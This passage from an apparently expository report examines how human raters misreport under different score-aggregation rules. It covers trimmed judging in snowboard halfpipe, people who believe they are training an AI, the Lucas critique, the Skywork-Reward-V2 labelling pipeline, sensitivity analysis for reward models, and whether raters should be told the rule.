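The ranking of scores shows the same pattern. With five judges and no bias, a compatriot judge would give the highest score 20% of the time. The actual share was about 28% for both men and women. With six judges, the unbiased share is 16.7%, and the actual shares were 19.4% for men and 21.2% for women. Only the women's share was still significantly above the unbiased share.

The study examines individual scores, so it tests for an incentive effect, but the aggregation effect is easy to calculate from the published results. One run received scores of 60, 58, 56, 53, 60 and 42. The average of all six is 54.83, and removing a 60 and the 42 raises it to 56.75. The two rules would differ by almost two points on this run even if no judge had changed a score. This difference is much larger than the effect of the fall in bias, which would have lowered a five-judge average by only about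 0.05 points. But on most runs the scores are closer together, and trimming changes the result much less.

The larger panel is one of several other possible explanations for the fall in bias. Suppose a compatriot gives 90 and the other four judges average 88, a gap of 2 points. If a sixth judge also gives 90, the others' average rises to 88.4 and the gap shrinks to 1.6, although nobody has changed their score. Krumer and colleagues show that this arithmetic effect can explain a reduction of at most 20%, while their overall estimate of the bias fell by 66%. But a larger panel also gives each judge less influence, and so less reason to exaggerate.

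From the 2019/20 season, the head judge also received an automatic alert when scores were unusually far apart. A judge tempted to favour a compatriot might have feared the alert more than the trimming. Krumer and colleagues note that the spread of scores did not shrink after the alert was introduced. This is evidence against a general effect, but the alert could still have affected the scores judges gave compatriots.

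Changes in the panel's membership may be a bigger problem. Of the 55 judges in the data, 29 judged before the rule change and 38 after it, so only 12 judged in both periods. The model adjusts for how strict each judge is, but not for how much each one favours compatriots. If the new judges were fairer than the ones they replaced, the bias would have fallen even without the rule change. Comparing the same 12 judges before and after the change would avoid this problem, but with much less data. Snowboard halfpipe, which has always trimmed its scores, could be another check. If the bias also fell there over the same years, trimming is unlikely to be the reason.

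### Whether reputation explains the difference

The halfpipe study suggests that removing only the top and bottom scores makes judges fairer, but the same kind of trimming had little effect in the laboratory experiment. Krumer and colleagues propose that trimming might work because judges care about their reputations. Official results show every judge's score and, since the rule change, also mark the deleted ones. A judge who wants to seem impartial may therefore avoid giving a compatriot a score that would be crossed out as too high. The students in the Cyprus experiment, by contrast, were anonymous and had no career to protect.

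Trimming does not remove a judge's motive to help a compatriot. Suppose five judges score a run at 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88, and a sixth, from the competitor's country, thinks it deserves 85. An honest score gives a result of 84.25. If the sixth judge reports 95 instead, the rule drops it as the highest score, but the 88 now counts and the result rises to 85. The judge gives up some reputation to gain the compatriot three-quarters of a point. A judge who cares more about reputation than about that gain will report 85.

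Two facts make the explanation less convincing. Judges' scores were already public before the change, so anyone could have noticed a judge who was generous to compatriots. The rule also deletes two of six scores on every run, so even a perfectly fair judge would have about a third of their scores deleted, and a single deletion is weak evidence of bias. Reputation could matter only if someone noticed a pattern or judges thought someone might.

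Trimming could also reduce the bias even if judges don't care about their reputations. In the example, any score above 88 gives the same trimmed result of 85, whereas under a plain mean every extra point raises the result and gives the judge a reason to go further. A judge who dislikes exaggerating, or fears the head judge, would stop earlier when the panel trims, so the scores would be less biased, though still not sincere.

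The laboratory and halfpipe results may be closer than they seem. A judge who wants a higher score than anyone else on the panel most resembles the students with the highest and lowest ideals. Those students' votes were on average 16.8 points from their ideals under the Olympic mean and 18.7 under the ordinary mean, a statistically significant reduction of about 10%. A 10% reduction in the judges' bias would be about 0.04 points, well within the confidence interval for the halfpipe estimate. Both studies are therefore consistent with a small effect of trimming, and the halfpipe data are too imprecise to show that reputation made the effect larger.

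A more direct test would trim scores in two groups of judges and publish the deleted scores for only one group. For raters, reputation would depend on who sees the deletions and what consequences follow. A contractor who knows that a supervisor counts removed scores is in a similar position to the judges, but may respond by trying to match the panel's scores. The halfpipe study could use judges' nationalities to detect bias. Most feedback data has no such obvious way to identify raters who would want a particular response to win.

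### People who know they are training an AI

In studies from 2023, 2024 and 2025, Treiman, Ho and Kool examined whether people behave differently when they believe an AI will learn from them. Participants could accept or reject proposals for dividing a sum of money. Rejecting a proposal left both sides with nothing, so turning down $2 out of $10 cost the participant $2. Participants who were told they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than those who were not, and they continued to do so after the training ended.

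This is direct evidence of an outcome incentive. People gave up money to influence what they thought an AI would learn, which casts some doubt on the assumption that paid participants don't care how a model behaves. Their answers also differed from those they would have given if no AI had been learning from them. In the terms used here, these answers were misreports, even though people gave them to make the AI fairer.

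The experiments did not vary the aggregation rule, so they can't show whether announcing a median instead of a mean would have changed anyone's choices. They compared training with no training, which is closer to the control arm in which a team promises not to use the ratings. Many people also have firm views about fairness with money, whereas someone comparing two summaries of a news article may not care as much about what the model learns.

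If people keep the habits they formed while training an AI, a team can't get sincere ratings just by telling its current raters that the next batch won't be used. It would need new raters for that arm of the experiment.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned a language model's raters to different announced rules and compared their ratings. Each existing study has only some features of such an experiment. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied people who believed they were training an AI, but did not change the rule. In their field experiment, Puppe and Rollmann announced rules at random to students who had real preferences, but the students were dividing a small budget. In the laboratory studies, researchers changed the rule clearly and could measure misreports, but they had paid participants to want particular results. A developer can calculate the aggregation effect on its own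 ratings today, but it has no reliable estimate of the incentive effect from other projects.

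## Using the results in reward models and preference datasets

Developers often reuse saved ratings under a new aggregation rule, sometimes years after another company collected them. But raters gave those ratings under particular conditions, including their beliefs about the original rule and how their employer paid them. A dataset collected under one rule therefore doesn't show how raters would have answered under another.

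A team that adopts a robust rule only after collecting ratings risks getting a different result than if it had announced the rule beforehand. In the five-rater example, the median of the saved ratings is 0, but it would have been 3 if the team had told raters in advance that it would use the median.

### The Lucas critique

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas objected to testing new policies on statistical models fitted to past behaviour, because people had adapted their behaviour to the old policies and would adapt it to the new ones. Past data showed, for instance, that unemployment was lower when inflation was high. If a government raised inflation permanently to create jobs, firms and workers would come to expect it, and the old relationship would no longer hold.

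According to *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis paper, the standard method of evaluating policy changed the policy rules without letting people's expectations respond. Re-aggregation has the same limitation because it changes the aggregation rule but keeps the ratings fixed. The paper's remedy was to rerun existing economic models with expectations that fit the new policy.

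A feedback team can try something similar by inferring from the ratings what people probably wanted. Suppose an analyst sees the reports 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and assumes that all five raters were trying to pull the mean towards their own view. The mean is 4, so the three raters who reported 0 wanted a result of 4 or less. They are a majority, so the median of the sincere ratings lies between 0 and 4. This range is less convenient than a single number, but it includes the correct answer of 3.

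Performative prediction is a related problem in machine learning, in which a model's predictions change what they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this can happen without anyone gaming the system. Likewise, raters who read less carefully after an announcement need not be trying to game the system.

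Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split a new model's error in a way that closely resembles the split between aggregation and incentive effects:

error in use = error on existing data + change in error because people respond to the model

They also distinguish a stable model, which no other model beats on the data that its own use produces, from an optimal one, which does best when each model is judged on the data that its own use produces. The same distinction can apply to aggregation rules. When raters expect a mean, the mean of their ratings is closer than the median to the five raters' sincere scores (an average distance of 3 against 4.6), and collecting more such ratings would favor the mean every time. But announcing and using the median would change the ratings and reduce the average distance to 2.8.

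### How misreports reach the reward model

Exaggerated scores can increase the differences between rewards. Suppose ten people score two responses and a team uses the mean scores as rewards. Six people give A a 7 and B a 5, and the other four give A a 5 and B a 6, so A leads by 0.8 points. If everyone instead gives 10 to the response they prefer and 0 to the other, A leads by 2 points. The ranking is the same, but the policy will favour A more strongly. If the policy starts with equal probabilities for A and B, and training multiplies each by exp(r), where r is the response's reward, it will choose A 88% of the time instead of 69%.

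False answers to comparisons can change the ranking, as they did when the A supporters in the earlier example claimed to prefer C to B. Random mistakes are less harmful. If 60% of people prefer A to B and each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, 56% of the recorded answers will still favour A on average. Errors can reverse the preference only if most of them favour B.

Conformity removes real disagreement from the data and makes the reward model overconfident. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, but two-thirds of the rest also choose A because their pay depends on agreement. The data then show a 90% preference for A, and the fitted reward difference rises from 0.85 to 2.20. Testing the model on held-out answers from the same raters would not reveal the problem, because 90% of those answers also favour A. Detecting it would require answers from raters whose pay doesn't depend on agreement.

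### When a small human-labelled set guides AI labelling

Some developers use human ratings to guide AI systems that label far more data, so a misreport can affect many pairs that the rater never saw. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes one such process. A team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs of responses from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million to train reward models. Fewer than 20 human raters worked on the project over about nine months. At the reported 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, they would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or one for every 220 to 330 pairs in the final set.

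The process has five main steps:

1. Language models describe each pair, including how objective and controversial the question is, and write a guideline for judging it. Human raters check these notes for a small set of pairs and choose the better response, using search engines and AI tools where necessary. Their choices are the "gold" labels.
2. The team trains a reward model on labels from language models, called "silver" labels, and keeps the version that agrees best with the gold labels.
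3. It finds gold pairs that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieves similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A gold pair that the model gets wrong brings in up to eight others, while one that it gets right with 70% confidence brings in up to three.
4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and the team combines their answers. It goes through steps 2 to 4 eight times, adding new human labels along the way.
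5. The team trains another reward model on the gold labels alone. It uses this model, the best earlier reward model and the language models to filter the tens of millions of remaining pairs, with no further human labelling.

Suppose a rater falsely prefers B on a gold pair and the reward model correctly prefers A. The process treats this as the model's mistake, so step 3 retrieves eight similar pairs, the maximum, and step 4 may give the language models the false label as an example to follow. The false label also helps train the model that filters the remaining data in step 5, where it may help remove correct labels. For one version of its reward model, the team also added discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

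One false label probably does little damage, because the language models are given several examples and most of the others will be correct. A rater who consistently misreports on one topic is more dangerous, because similar examples will then reinforce the same error. With fewer than 20 raters, the average person supplied over 5% of the gold labels, and one person could have supplied most of the labels on a specialised topic.

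The process also gives raters opportunities to conform. They worked from guidelines that language models had drafted, and for many objective questions the models had already judged whether each response was correct. A rater in a hurry could accept the models' judgment, which would then be fed back to language models as a human label. The team prioritized clear-cut pairs and discarded those that raters could not decide. The team acknowledges that its guidelines may not fully capture minority preferences.

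There is no evidence that Skywork's raters misreported, and their work improved the reward models. In a test on an earlier version of the data, the average benchmark score reached 79 after eight rounds with human guidance, compared with about 74 when only language models and a reward model did the filtering. But if a small set of labels can improve the model this much, errors in those labels can also do considerable harm.

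The paper's main check on the AI labels would not detect such errors. With gold examples in the prompt, AI labels matched the gold labels on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones, up from 75% and 63% without human guidance. But language models that copied a rater's misreports would also score higher on this test. In a separate check of the final filter, people agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. This second check is better evidence, although people who follow the same guidelines may share the same bias.

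A team can protect itself by having new raters on different pay terms relabel some of the gold pairs before it uses them as examples. At Skywork's estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, relabeling 2,000 pairs would cost $200 to $1,400.

### A sensitivity analysis

A team that doesn't know how many raters misreport can calculate how many would have to misreport to change the result. Suppose 100 people rank three responses. Sixty rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A, the same proportions as in the earlier five-person example. The team fits a pooled Bradley-Terry model and wants to know how the result would change if some A supporters ranked B last. The table sets C's reward to 0.

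| Raters who falsely place B last | Reward for A | Reward for B | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.24 | 1.55 | B |
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.17 | B |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.85 | A and B tie |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.55 | A |

The ranking changes once more than 20% of all raters, or a third of the A supporters, misreport. The team can compare this threshold with what it knows about its raters. A fifth of a large anonymous workforce is unlikely to coordinate its misreporting, but members of a campaign group might.

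The effect of false answers on the ranking depends on which answers are false as well as how many. Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast their study of strategic raters with research that assumes an adversary has corrupted a given share of the data. The 100 people make 300 comparisons. An adversary who could change any answer would need to alter only 11 to change the ranking, by switching B supporters' choices from B to A. The A supporters already choose A over B, so they need 21 false answers about B and C. Flipping answers at random would not change the expected ranking if fewer than half were flipped. A team that tests its data only with random errors will therefore conclude that the ranking is safer than it is.

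The same method can test whether existing ratings contain misreports. Suppose 30 people reported the ranking A over B over C, another 30 reported A over C over B, and 40 reported B over C over A. A wins the Borda count with 120 points to B's 110. If more than ten of the 30 people who placed B last really preferred it to C, B would have won on sincere rankings.

For a full dataset, the team should simulate misreporting by randomly selecting raters, rather than individual answers, and changing those raters' answers in the direction that theory predicts. It should then refit the reward model and count the prompts whose top response changes. Repeating this with different random selections of 5%, 10% and 20% of raters shows how quickly the ranking becomes unreliable. The team should compare these changes with the variation between random seeds.

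### Choosing between re-aggregation, a pilot and a strategyproof rule

| Approach | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Re-aggregate the old ratings | Each rater has little influence, pay doesn't depend on agreement, and raters don't know the old rule and won't learn the new one |
| Run a pilot with two announced rules | One of those conditions fails, and a plausible change in ratings could alter the decision |
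| Choose a strategyproof rule | Raters have strong reasons to influence the result, and the team can't measure or tolerate the likely misreports |

Re-aggregation is enough only if all the conditions in the first row hold. A large panel doesn't help if raters earn a bonus for matching it, and five specialists on fixed pay can still exaggerate if they know that the team averages their scores. A team that meets the conditions should still run the sensitivity analysis, since it takes only computing time.

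If a condition fails, the next step depends on how close the decision is. Suppose a response scores 6.2 when the new rule is applied to the old ratings, and the team accepts anything above 5. The incentive effect would have to lower the score by 1.2 points to change the decision. A pilot that estimates a fall of 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.18, makes that very unlikely. But if the response had scored 5.3, the same pilot would suggest that it will probably fall below the threshold. The team can keep the pilot small by focusing on responses that are near the threshold or that raters disagree about, but the result may then not apply to other responses.

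A pilot is of little use when motives will be much stronger in the real process, as in a public consultation that attracts organised groups only once the result counts. The team may then prefer a strategyproof rule, even though it can sacrifice most of the achievable welfare in the worst case. The team can still use pilot ratings to estimate how much welfare would probably be lost, by checking how often the median and the mean choose different responses and how strongly the losing side objects. A rule that repeatedly overrides a minority with a lot at stake may be worse than one that a few people can exploit.

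The team has to choose the aggregation rule before it collects ratings and make sure that raters understand it. The rule must also fit what raters want, since a median protects the score of each response from strategic ratings but not the choice between responses. Sometimes it is easier to keep the rule and pay raters a fixed rate or add more of them to each panel.

### Whether to tell raters the rule

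The argument for withholding the aggregation rule from raters is that they need to know it to exploit it. In *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, Holliday and Pacuit (2019) studied voters who know that one of several voting methods will decide the result, but not which one. Using a computer program, they found cases in which this uncertainty reduces or removes the incentive to misreport, even for a voter who knows how everyone else will vote.

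Suppose two raters rank B over A over C and two others rank C over A over B. A fifth rater prefers A to B and B to C, and knows the team will choose either the response with the most first choices or the one with the highest Borda count.

| Fifth rater's ranking | Most first choices | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (sincere) | B and C tie | A wins |
| B, A, C (misreport) | B wins | B wins |

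The misreport helps the rater under the first rule by preventing a possible win for C, but hurts under the second by making B win instead of A. A cautious rater would therefore answer sincerely.

The choice of rules matters, however. As in the earlier lottery example, a rater who doesn't know whether a mean or a median will be used can still have every reason to report 10.

A team that withholds the aggregation rule from raters could also choose whichever rule gives the result it wants. Holliday and Pacuit argue that whoever runs the vote should fix the method before seeing any votes, and can reveal it afterwards to explain the result. In a feedback project, the team could record its choice with an outside party before collecting ratings. Raters' uncertainty about the rule will be harder to maintain in a second round, once they have learned which rule the team used in the first.

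Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on raters' ignorance of the aggregation rule to relying on secrecy for computer security. Long-term raters may work out the rule from their bonuses or from one another. Raters who aren't told the rule may also guess at it, and some may exaggerate because they assume their ratings will be averaged.

People whose views will shape a public system also have a reasonable claim to know how their answers count, and they can't check that a team followed its rule without knowing what it was. The Lucas critique implies a practical reason for disclosure, since a team can predict how raters will respond to a rule only if it knows what they believe the rule is. If the rule is strategyproof, raters need to know this to see that exaggeration can't help them, though a long technical explanation may confuse them.

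On balance, a team should announce a strategyproof rule briefly and plainly. If its rule is easy to exploit and raters have strong views, it can reasonably name a few possible rules, fix one in advance and reveal it at the end. In an ordinary project with many paid raters, the choice may make little difference to the ratings, but the team should still record what it told them.

### What a dataset's record should include

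Anyone who wants to apply a new rule to a preference dataset needs to know:

- each individual rating on its original scale, with an anonymous ID for the rater
- what the team told raters about aggregation, in the exact words, and anything they could have learned from feedback or bonuses
- how the team paid raters, and what could earn them a bonus or cost them work
- which ratings the team removed and why, with the removed ratings included if possible
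- what raters knew about the model and the purpose of the project, whether they could see other people's answers, and which AI tools they could use.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference documents its filtering well, giving the full procedure for dropping scores and items. A reader with the individual scores could reproduce the labels and try a different procedure. The reader would still need to find out whether the raters knew the procedure and whether a dropped score counted against the person who gave it.

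The description of Skywork's data covers tools and procedures in detail. It lists the AI systems that raters could use, estimates the cost of each label, and discloses that some of the paper's authors worked as unpaid raters. Its account of the raters does not explain how the team paid the others or whether anyone's work depended on agreement. The 40 or so original sources raise a further problem because each has its own history of instructions, pay and filtering. The Skywork team keeps a file of each source's origin and licence terms, and could record the rating conditions there.

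Ratings can be closely tied to the setting in which they were collected. One example is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The Skywork team trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 existing datasets. The model trained on the larger of two Arena datasets scored 69.4 on a benchmark made from Arena votes, higher than the model trained on any other single dataset, but averaged only 61.7 across all seven benchmarks. The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 65.5 on the Arena benchmark and averaged 68.2 across all seven. The Arena dataset and the Arena benchmark share visitors, prompt style and rating conditions, so the comparison can't show which of these matters most. With a record of what visitors knew about how their votes would be used, other researchers could at least look for datasets that differ in only one respect.
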